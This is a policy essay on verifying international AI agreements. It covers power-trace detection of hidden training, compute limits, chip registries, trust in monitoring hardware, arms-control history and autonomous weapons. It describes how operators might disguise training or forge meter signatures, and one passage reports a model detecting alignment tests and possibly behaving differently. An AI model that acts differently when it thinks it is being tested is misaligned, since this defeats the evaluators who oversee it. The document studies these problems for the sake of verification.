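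Like Harack and colleagues, Scher and Thiergart doubted that signals such as power use would reveal what a chip was doing. Some newer results are more encouraging. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) made 930 five-second recordings of the electric current flowing into a chip while it ran 17 language models and 25 programs unrelated to AI. Their software could tell training from other work with 97 per cent accuracy, even for models that were new to it. Training was easy to recognise partly because the chip updates the model at regular intervals.

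*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested four ways of disguising training. One of them reduced detection to between 48 and 88 per cent, though a second test that looked for individual updates brought it back to at least 98 per cent. Software that has learned to recognise known disguises may do badly against a new one.

Kimpson's experiment avoids this problem by teaching the software only what permitted activity looks like, so that anything else sets off an alarm. It used 23.4 hours of recordings from a single Nvidia H200 chip hosted by the engineering firm Amodo. The chip was permitted to sit idle or run a finished model. The software flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second periods that contained training, including training disguised in five different ways. In a continuous test, it caught all 188 episodes of hidden training, typically within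 three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted activity.

One false alarm in 8.8 hours on one chip would be far too many in a real data centre, because at that rate 100,000 chips would produce about 270,000 a day. Verifiers could ignore isolated alarms and look for thousands at the same time, since a large training run keeps many chips busy for weeks. But Kimpson tested only one chip running a very small model, so nobody knows yet how well this would work.

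The method also depends on an honest recording of the permitted work. If the recording was incomplete, the monitor usually raised constant alarms, so the verifier would at least know something was wrong. If the operator had corrupted the recording, the monitor could miss hidden training. Kimpson did not test an operator who kept adjusting the disguise to evade detection, as a government with a lot at stake probably would.

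In an earlier demonstration, which Harack describes, the non-profit OpenMined, Britain's AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic showed that organisations could inspect code together and then run it on private data from more than one of them, without revealing their data to each other. The method relies on confidential computing, a feature of recent chips that keeps data hidden even from the machine's owner. Harack thinks this is good enough for checking commercial models but warns against relying on it where the United States or China might try hard to break it.

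None of these experiments covers the whole procedure. Amodo's pilot, which combines network taps with repeated computation, comes closest. The firm is working separately on power analysis and on ways to wipe a chip's memory. IFP, a Washington think tank, wrote in August 2026 that, by some optimistic measures, barely 50 people worldwide were working on technical AI verification, and that most of the promising technologies were not yet working prototypes.

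### How large a hidden training run would be

Meters can't be used to monitor a data centre that nobody knows about. Knowing how large such a data centre would have to be makes it easier to find. The power-reading example assumed that each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and uses 1.4 kilowatts, which roughly fits the H100 that Nvidia introduced in 2022. At that rate, a chip does 3.1 × 10²¹ operations in 90 days, so a run of 10²⁷ operations in that time would take about 320,000 chips and 450 megawatts.

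Newer chips can do the same computation with less hardware and power, which leaves inspectors a smaller installation to find. The table shows what a 90-day run would require under the limits in published proposals, assuming that a chip from Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, does 10¹⁵ useful operations a second and needs 2 kilowatts. These are round figures, and the true ones depend on the model and the number format the company uses.

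| Size of run | H100 chips | Power | Blackwell chips | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ operations | 320,000 | 450 MW | 130,000 | 260 MW |
| 10²⁵ operations | 3,200 | 4.5 MW | 1,300 | 2.6 MW |
| 10²⁴ operations | 320 | 0.45 MW | 130 | 0.26 MW |

Training more slowly also leaves less hardware to detect. Over a full year instead of 90 days, the largest run would need only about 32,000 Blackwell chips and 63 megawatts.

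A strict limit is therefore much harder to police than a loose one. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes the limit of 10²⁴ operations to stop progress towards superintelligence. A training run that size would fit in an ordinary office building, so the agreement would forbid anyone to keep more computing power than 16 H100s outside monitored sites, and would require approval and monitoring for any training run above 10²² operations. Inspectors would be looking for equipment that cost about half a million dollars in 2025.

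### Looking for undeclared chips

Satellites are most useful for detecting the largest sites. A data centre drawing 450 megawatts uses as much electricity as about 370,000 American homes. It takes many months to build and turns nearly all of its electricity into heat that infrared sensors can pick up. But satellites would have little chance of detecting a site that uses half a megawatt.

Electricity supply records can reveal a large customer with no obvious reason to use so much power, or show that a declared data centre draws more than its declared chips need. But an aluminium smelter may use as much electricity as a very large data centre, and a site with its own generators may not appear in the grid's records.

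Scher and Thiergart would put more effort into tracking chips than searching for buildings. Few companies can make advanced chips, so verifiers could start at the factories and follow each chip through sale, installation and destruction. In *Part III* of a study of tamper-resistant AI hardware, Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose an international registry of chip factories, important chips and data centres. They think it could probably leave out the graphics cards in home computers.

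The registry would have to be very accurate. If a country had 5 million Blackwell chips and inspectors could account for all but 2 per cent, 100,000 chips would be missing. In 90 days those chips could do nearly 8 × 10²⁶ operations, which is most of the computing allowed under the largest limit in the table. Some chips would be missing for innocent reasons, such as breakage or careless paperwork, so a gap alone would not prove a violation. Chips sold before the agreement would be the hardest to trace. China also makes some of its own AI chips, so the sales records of foreign suppliers would not cover its whole stock.

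Intelligence agencies can look for what is missing from the records. IFP wants American agencies to collect more information on Chinese AI companies, chip firms and regulators, using human sources and intercepted communications. It argues that the agencies would have to do much of the verification if governments needed a deal before the technical tools were ready. Such evidence is hard to use in a dispute, because an agency that reveals how it found a secret data centre may lose the source.

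Whistleblowers are more likely to expose a secret project that needs many people. Suppose that each person who knows about a violation has a one in 200 chance of reporting it in a given year. The chance that at least one of them reports it that year is 92 per cent if 500 people know, but 22 per cent if only 50 do. The real chance for each person could be much lower in a country that treats such a report as treason. A secret project may also need fewer people as AI takes over more of AI research.

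Weak detection methods can be fairly strong when combined. If sales records have a 50 per cent chance of exposing a hidden site, intelligence 40 per cent and satellites 30 per cent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 79 per cent, provided the three are independent. They probably aren't, since a government that hides its buildings well is likely to be good at hiding its purchases too.

### What governments could check now

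Besides the rules on data centres and weapons, Harack and colleagues considered whether states could verify several other kinds of AI agreement.

| Agreement | In 2025 | After five years of serious effort |
|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Share AI chips | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Pool resources for an international goal | Yes | Yes |
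| Detect and respond to AI emergencies through monitoring of computing | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computing in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI in weapons | Very limited | Limited |

The "political limits" are that a state handing over knowledge or chips has to accept the risk that the other state will misuse them. The agreements that Harack and colleagues thought were already verifiable involve sharing, while those that would require restraint scored badly.

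Harack and colleagues conclude that AI computing in data centres could be monitored within five years, even under unfavourable conditions. They assume that developers can spread training over many sites, that algorithms will improve quickly, that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that a treaty may have to cover that work in detail. Their plan needs special monitoring hardware in data centres and at least one jointly verified data centre to do the checking. The five years begin only when a serious effort does, and a field of about 50 people does not yet qualify by the standards of nuclear verification.

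Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about an early agreement. They accept that most of the technology they discuss needs years of work, but argue that physical access can often take its place. Inspectors who can walk through a data centre, count the chips, watch them on camera and perhaps look at the code do not need a device that reveals only a yes or no answer. Scher and colleagues take the same approach in their draft agreement. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips, and devices built into the chips would gradually take over.

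This seems to contradict the "no" from Harack and colleagues because the two studies make different assumptions about politics. Scher and Thiergart assume leaders badly want an agreement and will open their data centres to get one, while Harack and colleagues assume governments will insist on protecting their secrets. The second assumption looks safer in ordinary times, given how governments have reacted to inspectors in the past, though a frightening AI accident might quickly change that.

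Another option, though a crude one, is to shut data centres down, which inspectors can easily confirm with almost no new technology. IFP expects that a reliable deal made today would have to depend on large-scale inspections or shutdowns, both of which it would like to avoid. It warns that "pacing" AI development, which many people in the industry now support, could then become a euphemism for pausing it. Better instruments would allow a narrower agreement, in which the same chips could keep serving customers while verifiers checked that nobody was using them for a forbidden training run.

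### Why a limit on training compute weakens

Limits on training compute are useful because larger training runs have generally produced more capable models, but several trends are making training compute a less reliable guide to capability.

In distributed training, many data centres work on the same model. A run of 10²⁷ operations spread evenly over 100 sites would need only 2.6 megawatts of Blackwell chips at each. Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips, for example, could have fast links inside it but only a slow link to the outside. That link could carry text to customers but would be too slow for the huge updates that chips exchange during training. They think this would need only minor changes to existing equipment. It would become less effective if developers found ways to train with less communication.

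Better algorithms are a more serious problem because they affect every method of monitoring. Suppose they cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. A model that takes 10²⁷ operations to train now would take about 4 × 10²⁴ after five years, which about 530 Blackwell chips could do in 90 days. Harack and colleagues allow the same five years for building the monitoring system. By then, the verifiers might be able to check a limit of 10²⁷ operations very well, but the limit would no longer keep anyone from building the kind of model that had worried the negotiators.

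Recent data suggest that AI progress may have become faster, though the cause is uncertain. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the pretraining loss of the company's models in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki 2026). Pretraining is the first and traditionally largest stage of training, and the loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain 2026), an analysis for the research group METR, found that OpenAI's loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than between 2022 and 2025. The test text came from OpenAI's own code, so the figures may not apply equally to other subjects.

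If better algorithms caused the faster fall in loss, compute limits are going out of date more quickly than before, but if OpenAI just used much more computing, a limit would still have caught the model. The LessWrong post *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) argues for a mixture of the two. On this account, OpenAI had struggled for two years to make its pretraining runs larger, and when it solved the problem, two years of research and a stock of unused computing took effect together. The jump would then be partly a one-off. A graph of loss against release dates can't test this explanation because it doesn't show how much computing each model took.

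Pachocki proposed using the loss itself as a common limit. Each company would promise not to go below a certain loss until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. The limit would stay meaningful as algorithms improved, because loss measures the result of training rather than the computing used. Verifiers could test a declared model's loss in a jointly guarded data centre, as long as the test text stayed secret. They would still have to search for undeclared models as before.

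But loss doesn't measure what happens after pretraining. Companies now also use a lot of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and the training rewards its successes. Anthropic's chief science officer made this objection in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which also published Anthropic's own loss figures in reply to OpenAI's. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a general scale of ability. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. A limit on pretraining alone would give companies a reason to shift more of their effort to reinforcement learning.

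An agreement on total training compute could count reinforcement learning. Scher and colleagues propose a separate, lower limit of 10²³ operations for training that starts from an existing model. But reinforcement learning may be harder to monitor, because chips spend much of their time generating answers, as they do when serving customers. Kimpson's experiment did not include reinforcement learning. Developers can also make a finished model more capable by letting it work longer on each question, and a limit on training does not count that computing.

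Negotiators could lower the limit every year or two, but each reduction would bring more ordinary businesses under inspection and make hidden runs harder to find. They could also restrict the supply of new chips. Scher and colleagues would go further and ban research into better training methods. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research, few enough for interviews and whistleblower programmes to be of some use. However, research needs much less equipment than training, and monitoring power use would not reveal a new idea.

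Baker and colleagues doubt that any agreement could permanently stop AI from reaching a particular level of ability. They think verification should monitor the most advanced systems, so that governments have time to understand new dangers and prepare defences before everyone else can build similar systems.

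## What the parties must still trust when machines do the monitoring

In principle, a data centre guarded by both China and the United States could let American officials check a Chinese training run without any American seeing the model. Harack and colleagues lean towards the view that technology can replace trust between rivals. They point out that the internet already depends on cryptography for verification worldwide, and they think governments could check AI computations on a similar scale while keeping their secrets.

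Good monitoring equipment would remove the need for some kinds of trust. American verifiers would no longer have to believe what a Chinese company told them about its chips. But they would have to trust that the equipment's readings were accurate, even though people with an interest in the result would have designed it, installed it or interpreted those readings.

| Monitoring layer | What no longer needs trust | What still does |
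|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | The operator's account of what each chip ran | That the designer and the factory added nothing hidden, and that nobody has copied the chip's secret signing key |
| Network taps and cryptographic commitments | The company's word that it has not changed its records | That the taps cover every cable, and that nobody can break the cryptography |
| Power meters and other analogue sensors | The operator's account of how hard the chips worked | That the meters are genuine and the reference recordings honest |
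| Repeating part of the work in a joint data centre | The claim that the declared code and data produced the declared result | That the joint data centre neither fakes results nor leaks secrets |
| Tests of the finished model | The developer's account of what the model can do | That the model behaves the same way outside the test |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Part of the government's assurance that it has no secret project | That staff can speak freely and are telling the truth |
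| National intelligence | Part of the government's assurance that its declaration is complete | That the agency has read the evidence correctly and, for other countries, that it is reporting honestly |

Engineers can make many of the entries in the last column less worrying. But in every row, governments still have to decide what an unclear result means, and engineers can do little about that.

### Chips that nobody can fully examine

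Nvidia's H100 contains 80 billion transistors, with parts only a few nanometres wide, beneath many layers of wiring. To see them all, an engineer has to strip away the layers one by one and photograph each with an electron microscope, which destroys the chip. X-ray methods that leave a chip intact can show details this small, but only over tiny areas. Even good photographs may not reveal tampering. In 2013 a team led by Georg Becker showed that someone could weaken a chip's random-number generator by changing the chemical treatment of a few transistors, without changing the visible layout.

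Running the chip and watching what it does cannot rule out a hidden function, because that function might respond only to one secret input. If the input is 128 bits long, there are about 3 × 10³⁸ possibilities, far too many to try.

China has already raised this problem with Nvidia. On 31 July 2025 the country's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned the company to explain "backdoor safety risks" in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. The regulator worried that someone could track the chips and turn them off remotely, according to CTV News' *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips*. Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors. The Trump administration had lifted its block on H20 sales about two weeks earlier.

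The regulator had some reason to ask. Quartz's *China questions Nvidia over fears of security risks with its H20 chip* reported that the regulator had pointed to the Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress that would require location tracking in AI chips under export restrictions. The US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had also said that the administration wanted China to remain "addicted" to American technology. Beijing also wanted Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips, which may have been another motive. A summons is not normally a penalty under Chinese law, as Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* explains, so it was an easy way to put pressure on Nvidia.

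Whatever the motive, Nvidia could not prove its denial. It could hand over documents, but the regulator could not confirm that every chip matched them. The dispute is awkward for AI verification because an international chip registry would benefit from the kind of location tracking that alarmed Beijing. American officials would presumably feel the same about a monitoring feature in a Huawei chip.

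Monitoring devices are easier to check than the chips they monitor because they can be much simpler. Intel's Pentium III processor of 2000 had 28 million transistors, and the H100 has nearly 3,000 times as many. A power meter could run on a chip simpler than the Pentium III, although a tap on a fast network cable would need a newer chip. Engineers from both countries could agree on a design, watch a factory make the chip with an old process, and compare samples with the design.

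They could also choose the samples at random. Suppose the two countries make 1,000 monitors together and dismantle 100 of them. If one side has secretly altered 30, the chance of finding at least one is 96 per cent. If it has altered only one, the chance is 10 per cent, but a single altered monitor would be of little use for cheating if the parties also decide at random where each device goes. A data centre with 50 monitors would probably not get the altered one, and if it did, the other 49 would still work.

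Random selection protects the verifier better than the host. A host that wants to cheat must control most of the monitors in a building, but a verifier that wants to spy may need only one. The host would therefore want to limit what each monitor can send, perhaps to a short message that the host can read first. Both sides would also depend on seals and guards to stop anyone from reaching the remaining devices after the selection.

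These remedies do not work for AI chips, because old manufacturing processes cannot make chips useful for training large models. It seems wiser to assume that either side may have tampered with the AI chips and to collect the evidence outside them.

### Cryptography and model tests

On 5 December 2026, two American AI companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, gave governments a reason to be less confident in cryptography. They disclosed in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that each, while testing unreleased models, had discovered that some of the cryptography used to secure the internet is weaker than it should be. The flaws come from the mathematics itself, so they have always existed. The companies did not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods. They said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, a newer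 set of algorithms meant to withstand quantum computers.

Three days earlier, the National Security Agency (NSA) had urged operators of the most sensitive American government systems to move to post-quantum algorithms immediately. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had received a briefing. Prince advised people to assume that the problem affected anything using RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography, the two older families of algorithms that most secure websites have relied on.

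If Prince's advice is correct, digital signatures are the part of an AI monitoring system most at risk. A meter or chip signs each reading with a secret key so that the verifier knows where the reading came from, and many devices use RSA or elliptic curves for this. A host that could forge the signature could send false readings that appear to come from the meter, without touching the meter.

Cryptographic commitments are probably safer, because they use hash functions, which rely on different mathematics. One of the US post-quantum standards is a signature scheme built entirely from hash functions. If the companies are right that those standards are unaffected, commitments that use the same functions should also be unaffected.

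Some of the damage from broken cryptography is permanent. The parties can replace a weak signature scheme and trust later readings, but they cannot take back secrets from a rival that has already recorded the encrypted traffic. The NSA warned that adversaries were collecting encrypted information to decrypt later. A company sending its model to a joint data centre would do better to carry it there on a drive than to rely on encryption that must last twenty years.

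For an agreement between rivals, the secrecy around the discovery may matter more than the weaknesses themselves. The US government knows which algorithms are weak, and the Chinese government may not. Chinese negotiators have to consider whether American agencies can already break the next algorithm that Washington recommends. The United States has to consider the same about algorithms that Beijing recommends, since, as Anthropic pointed out, labs outside the United States are also doing this research.

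A company could reduce the problem by committing to each file with two hash functions, one from an American standard and one from a Chinese standard. To substitute a different file later, it would have to defeat both at once. A flaw in either one might reveal something about the file, though. The parties would also need to be able to change algorithms quickly. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, argues that this agility is a better measure of readiness than faith in any single algorithm. But each change to a monitor's software gives someone an opportunity to tamper with it, so the two governments would have to examine the equipment again.

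Tests of a finished model have a different weakness, because the model may recognise them. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment test in 96 per cent of cases. This matters only if the model then behaves differently than it would elsewhere. Anthropic reported signs that the awareness had shaped a choice in 43 per cent of its own audit transcripts, but cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, criticises the company for giving little idea of how much the behaviour changed or in which direction. Two governments could therefore get a misleading answer even if their joint laboratory were perfectly secure and they agreed on every question.

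### How distrust changes the same evidence

Suppose that the equipment works as well as its designers promised. A monitoring system has a 90 per cent chance of raising an alarm in a given year if the rival is cheating, and a 10 per cent chance if it is not. For a government that began the year thinking there was a chance p that its rival was cheating, Bayes' rule gives the chance after an alarm as

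0.9p / (0.9p + 0.1(1 − p))

and the chance after a year of silence as

0.1p / (0.1p + 0.9(1 − p))

| Chance of cheating beforehand | After an alarm | After silence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 1% |
| 50% | 90% | 10% |
| 90% | 99% | 50% |

A fairly trusting government that put the chance of cheating at 10 per cent before the alarm should now put it at 50 per cent and ask for an explanation. One that started at 50 per cent should be nearly certain of cheating and may want to retaliate. Both have reasoned correctly from the same evidence. A government that started at 90 per cent would still think cheating as likely as not after a year without an alarm.

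A suspicious government can still change its mind. If each year's result is independent of the last, a government that starts out 90 per cent sure the other side is cheating will be down to 10 per cent after two years without a reported violation, and to about 1 per cent after three.

But the yearly results may not be independent, because a rival that has found a good hiding place will probably escape notice every year. Suppose instead that a government thinks 30 per cent of cheats would have a site that the monitors can never see. If it starts out believing there is a 50 per cent chance that its rival is cheating, no number of clean reports can bring that estimate below 23 per cent. If it starts at 90 per cent, the estimate can never fall below 73 per cent. To reassure such a government, the rival would have to show that it had no hidden site.

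The physicist Allan Krass, who wrote SIPRI's 1985 book on verification, thought this kind of suspicion had become common in Washington. He quotes Amrom Katz, an American specialist in aerial reconnaissance: "We have never found anything that the Soviets have successfully hidden." Krass rightly calls this a tautology, since nobody could have found something that was successfully hidden. It is still a reasonable warning about what monitors might miss, but it is a mistake to treat it as evidence that something is there.

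Krass also shows how the same data can seem to confirm opposite beliefs. His example is a mobile missile system in which a limited number of launchers move among many more shelters, and the owner opens some shelters at random for satellites to photograph. Suppose, for illustration, that a treaty allows 200 launchers among 4,600 shelters, and satellites photograph the inside of 460 of them. The photographs should show about 20 launchers if the owner is complying and about 26 if it has 60 extra. If they show 23, analysts who believe the owner is complying and analysts who believe it is cheating can both say the result fits what they expected.

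Monitoring can also prevent trust from growing. In an experiment that Krass describes, students supervised two workers but could watch only one of them closely. Both workers produced the same amount. When the supervisors then had to choose which worker to watch more carefully, nearly all chose the one they had already been watching. They seem to have reasoned that this worker might have done the job only because someone was looking. A government could interpret years of good behaviour by a closely monitored rival in the same way. It would have learned that monitoring deters cheating, but not much about what the rival would do without it.

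Krass doubts that verification that starts as a substitute for trust can ever build trust. The calculations above suggest that he is slightly too pessimistic, because clean results should reassure even a very suspicious government as long as it believes that the monitors would have caught a cheat. Too much trust can also distort a government's judgement. Krass gives the example of Stalin, who ignored clear signs in 1941 that Germany was about to invade.

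### The Krasnoyarsk radar and the end of the INF Treaty

American suspicion of the Krasnoyarsk radar was justified. The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory and facing outwards, so that they could not easily guide a defence of the interior. This one was hundreds of kilometres from the nearest border and faced north-east across Siberia. Moscow insisted that it was for tracking satellites, which would have made the location legal. Photographs could not disprove this, although the building closely resembled other Soviet early-warning radars.

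If the building was, say, four times as likely to look like that under the American explanation as under the Soviet one, someone who had put the chance of a violation at 10 per cent should have raised it to 31 per cent, and someone who had started at 50 per cent should have raised it to 80. In September 1987 Soviet officials let three Democratic members of Congress walk through the unfinished building. The visitors doubted the Soviet satellite explanation but thought the radar did not yet break the treaty. The Reagan administration had been calling it a violation for years, and Moscow eventually admitted it was.

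The Americans were right that there was a violation, but the officials who feared that Moscow was preparing a nationwide missile defence were probably wrong about the reason. Later accounts from Russia suggest that the military wanted to close a gap in its early-warning system and that Krasnoyarsk was cheaper than a legal site in the far north. Even a monitor that identified the type of radar perfectly would not have revealed this motive, which mattered a great deal in deciding how to respond.

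The dispute that ended the INF Treaty was harder to settle because the United States kept most of its evidence against Russia secret. The treaty banned land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing one, which it later identified as the 9M729. In 2018 American intelligence officials explained how they thought Russia had hidden the violation. They said Russia had first flown the missile well beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for missiles meant for ships or aircraft, and had then flown the same missile a shorter distance from a mobile launcher. Each test might have looked legal by itself, but by the officials' account the two together allowed Russia to develop a missile that the treaty banned.

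Russia replied that the 9M729 could fly only 480 kilometres. In January 2019 it displayed a launcher and a missile canister near Moscow for foreign military officers, but the Americans stayed away. They would have learned little by attending, because a canister looks much the same whether the missile inside can fly 480 kilometres or 2,000. A cheating state would have been about as likely to hold the display as a compliant one, so by Bayes' rule it should hardly have changed anyone's view of whether Russia was complying.

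The United States did not publish its flight data, presumably to protect its collection methods. NATO governments endorsed the accusation in December 2018 after seeing American intelligence, but the public had to take their word for it. The United States left the treaty in August 2019. The accusation now looks well founded, because Ukrainian officials said in 2025 that Russia had been firing the missile at Ukraine, in one case from more than 1,200 kilometres away.

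An AI dispute could easily go the same way. An intelligence agency might learn of a secret training run from an intercepted message that it could not reveal. The accused government might then invite journalists to tour a data centre, where they would see the chips but could not tell what the chips had been computing at the time of the alleged run.

### Adequate and effective verification

No verification system catches all cheating, so governments have to decide how much undetected cheating they can accept. According to Krass, the Nixon, Ford and Carter administrations called verification "adequate" if intelligence agencies would detect any militarily significant cheating in time for the United States to respond. Harold Brown, Carter's defence secretary, argued that this put the Soviet Union in a double bind, because cheating too small to be detected would not be worth the risk, and cheating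 large enough to matter would be detected.

The Reagan administration preferred the word "effective" to "adequate". It wanted positive evidence of compliance, not just an absence of important violations, and fewer ambiguous situations. Krass thought the new word was mainly meant to mark a break with earlier presidents, and later events partly supported him. By 1988, when the administration had its own treaty to defend in the Senate, its arms control adviser Paul Nitze was defining "effective" verification much as his predecessors had defined "adequate".

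The underlying disagreement was about which violations matter. Krass describes a "substantive" school that worries only about cheating with military consequences, and a "legalistic" school that thinks even trivial violations show whether a state keeps its word. A third group, which he calls "metaphysical", wants proof that no cheating is taking place, which no monitoring system could provide. When a senator of this persuasion asked Brown how his wife would feel if he told her he was "adequately faithful", Brown answered that it would depend on the alternative.

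A numerical threshold does not settle whether verification is adequate. Krass cites a proposal to stop making nuclear material for bombs, whose supporters thought verification would be adequate if it could detect secret production amounting to more than 10 per cent of the American stockpile over ten years. That threshold could let enough material for at least 1,000 weapons go undetected, even though one per cent a year sounds negligible. Brown pointed out that a president who called this adequate would probably be on the front page of the *New York Times*.

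A president defending an AI agreement would face the same difficulty. Suppose, as before, that the limit is 10²⁷ operations and the verifiers' accounts have a gap of 5 × 10²⁵. An engineer might call that adequate because the gap is only a twentieth of the limit. An opponent could reply, also correctly, that the gap is more than twice the computing that outside researchers think OpenAI used to train GPT-4.

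The standard also depends on what the checking is for. A government that only wants to deter its rival might accept a 30 per cent chance of detection, while one that wants to be sure of its own safety might demand 90 per cent. Krass thinks the choice depends on how hostile the two states are and what each would lose if the other cheated. Speed also matters. Daley argues that detecting a forbidden training run after someone has finished and copied the model provides information but no warning.

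Nancy Gallagher, a political scientist whose history of nuclear verification Daley draws on, gives an example of how politics enters verification. A country can muffle an underground nuclear explosion by setting it off in a large cavity. The United States tried this in 1966 in a Mississippi salt dome, using a cavity made by an earlier and much larger nuclear explosion. The seismic signal was about 70 times weaker than it would have been in solid salt. Opponents of a complete test ban could therefore say that a cheat might hide a substantial explosion, while supporters could reply that the cheat would first have to dig an enormous hole without anyone noticing. Both sides accepted the physics but disagreed about how likely a government was to go to such trouble and how much it would matter if it did.

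Daley expects the same argument about AI. It will often be hard to tell whether an objection identifies a real flaw or is just an excuse, because someone who opposes any limit may still have found a real flaw.

### Can better monitoring shrink the room for agreement?

Daley mainly argues that these problems make one another worse. A government that fears espionage restricts what the other side can see. The other government is then less certain of compliance, and its domestic critics use the uncertainty to demand a higher standard of proof. Meeting that standard requires more access, which makes the first government more afraid of espionage. AI speeds up this cycle, because software that is better at finding a forbidden training run in the data is also better at finding everything else there. Daley concludes that a technically stronger monitor can make agreement harder to reach.

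The earlier example of minimum and maximum transparency shows when he would be right. There, a deal held if the chance of detection was between 44 and 62.5 per cent, and a state whose inspectors had seen everything could get a payoff of 13 by breaking it. If better software raised that payoff to 17, the upper limit would fall to about 42 per cent, below the minimum needed to deter cheating, and no deal would hold. But if a better-designed monitor reduced the payoff to 9, there would be no upper limit. Whether a deal can hold depends on how much a monitor reveals for each unit of detection, which new technology can raise or lower.

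A case in *Technology and politics*, a chapter of Krass's book, supports Daley. During test flights, missiles send measurements to the ground by radio. The United States intercepted these signals from Soviet tests, partly to check compliance with a treaty limit on how much the missiles could carry. The measurements also helped it estimate the missiles' accuracy, which no treaty limited. In the mid-1970s the Soviet Union learned through espionage how good the American interception was and began encrypting the signals. SALT II, a 1979 treaty that the United States never ratified, banned encryption only where it impeded verification and left the two sides to argue about when it did. In January 1984 President Reagan accused the Soviet Union of violating the rule.

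So better monitoring led to less access, as Daley would predict, but the spiral eventually ended. In 1991, START banned most encryption of the signals and required each side to give the other recordings of its tests. Relations had improved a great deal by then.

Satellite photography is a counterexample. The Soviet Union called American photographic satellites illegal until 1963, then quietly dropped the objection, probably because it realised its own would be as useful. American officials made this easier by refusing to discuss how much their satellites could see. It also helped that a missile silo is hard to hide from a camera in orbit, whereas a country can easily encrypt a radio signal. Data from inside an AI data centre are more like the radio signals, since the host can withhold them. Daley's spiral is therefore a real danger for AI, at least where monitoring depends on the host handing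 over detailed records.

Harack and colleagues would avoid handing over such records by letting only the answers to agreed questions leave the jointly checked equipment. Better software cannot extract much from a single yes or no, but twenty well-chosen yes-or-no questions can distinguish between about a million possibilities, which is more than enough to work out when a company started training a model and how many chips it used. The parties would have to agree on the questions in advance and limit how often the verifier could ask them.

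Daley accepts much of this. He wants monitoring systems to have what he calls "filterability", meaning that the equipment separates evidence of compliance from other secrets, and that the inspected state can check what the other side collected and kept. He also accepts that a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical method of showing that a statement is true without revealing anything else, can set a firm limit on what a verifier learns. But the limit depends on assumptions, often including that nobody can solve some hard mathematical problem, and the announcement of 5 December is a reminder that such assumptions can fail. According to Daley, researchers have measured and reduced leaks in six narrowly defined verification tasks, but nobody has done so for a whole system facing a hostile government.

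Privacy-preserving designs therefore answer part of Daley's argument. If they work, a state can allow more checking without giving away more secrets, and his spiral need not start. But they cannot control what a rival learns by combining the results of the checks with satellite pictures, job advertisements and export records, and they do little to protect data that have already left the site. Daley suggests limiting how long the verifier may keep such data, since better software may later find things in them that nobody can find now. The host could watch the verifier delete a file, but no instrument could show that the verifier had not kept a copy elsewhere.

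## Confidence-building for AI between the United States and China

Limits on weapons that use AI are harder to verify than limits on data centres, because the weapons move around and their owners can change what they do within minutes by loading new software. Governments have hardly tried to verify limits on these weapons, and have instead made declarations and proposed rules of conduct. The United States and China have begun in much the same way with AI in general. In September 2026 they agreed to discuss its dangers and to warn each other of incidents, but the agreement gives neither country a way to check what the other reports.

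### The same drone with different software

Suppose a treaty banned drones that choose their own targets. A drone with a camera, a radio link and a small warhead might run a program that sends pictures to an operator and attacks only what the operator selects. With another program, the same drone would attack anything it recognised as a tank. It would look the same from outside in both cases, and probably from inside too, since one processor can run either program. Inspectors who read the software could not rule out that it would be replaced the next day.

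Letting a rival read the code that decides when to ask an operator would also put the owner at a serious disadvantage. That code is likely to be stored alongside the code that recognises targets and copes with jamming, and a rival who had studied the target-recognition code could build decoys to fool it.

Watching the weapon in action also does not show whether the weapon or a person chose the target. If a drone loses its radio link and then hits a moving lorry, it may have picked the lorry itself, or an operator may have picked it a minute earlier and left the drone to follow.

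Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, suggested a way to check after an attack whether a human had ordered it. The weapon's owner would record what the operator saw and ordered in each attack, and would give an international body a cryptographic commitment to the record. If another state later disputed the attack, the owner could produce the record and show that nobody had altered it since. This would make it hard to claim falsely, after the event, that an operator had been involved. The record would be little evidence of how carefully the operator had decided, because someone who approves 300 attacks an hour has 12 seconds for each. A country at war would also be reluctant to hand over its records, and might not keep any for the weapons it most wanted to hide.

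The American and Chinese governments do not mean the same thing by human control. American policy since 2012 has required "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which does not necessarily require a person to approve every attack. In a 2018 position paper, China defined lethal autonomous weapons by five features, including that nobody could stop the weapon once it had started and that it could extend its own abilities beyond what humans expected. Hardly any army wants a weapon it cannot stop, so a ban that used this definition would permit nearly everything armies are building.

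### Declarations on military AI

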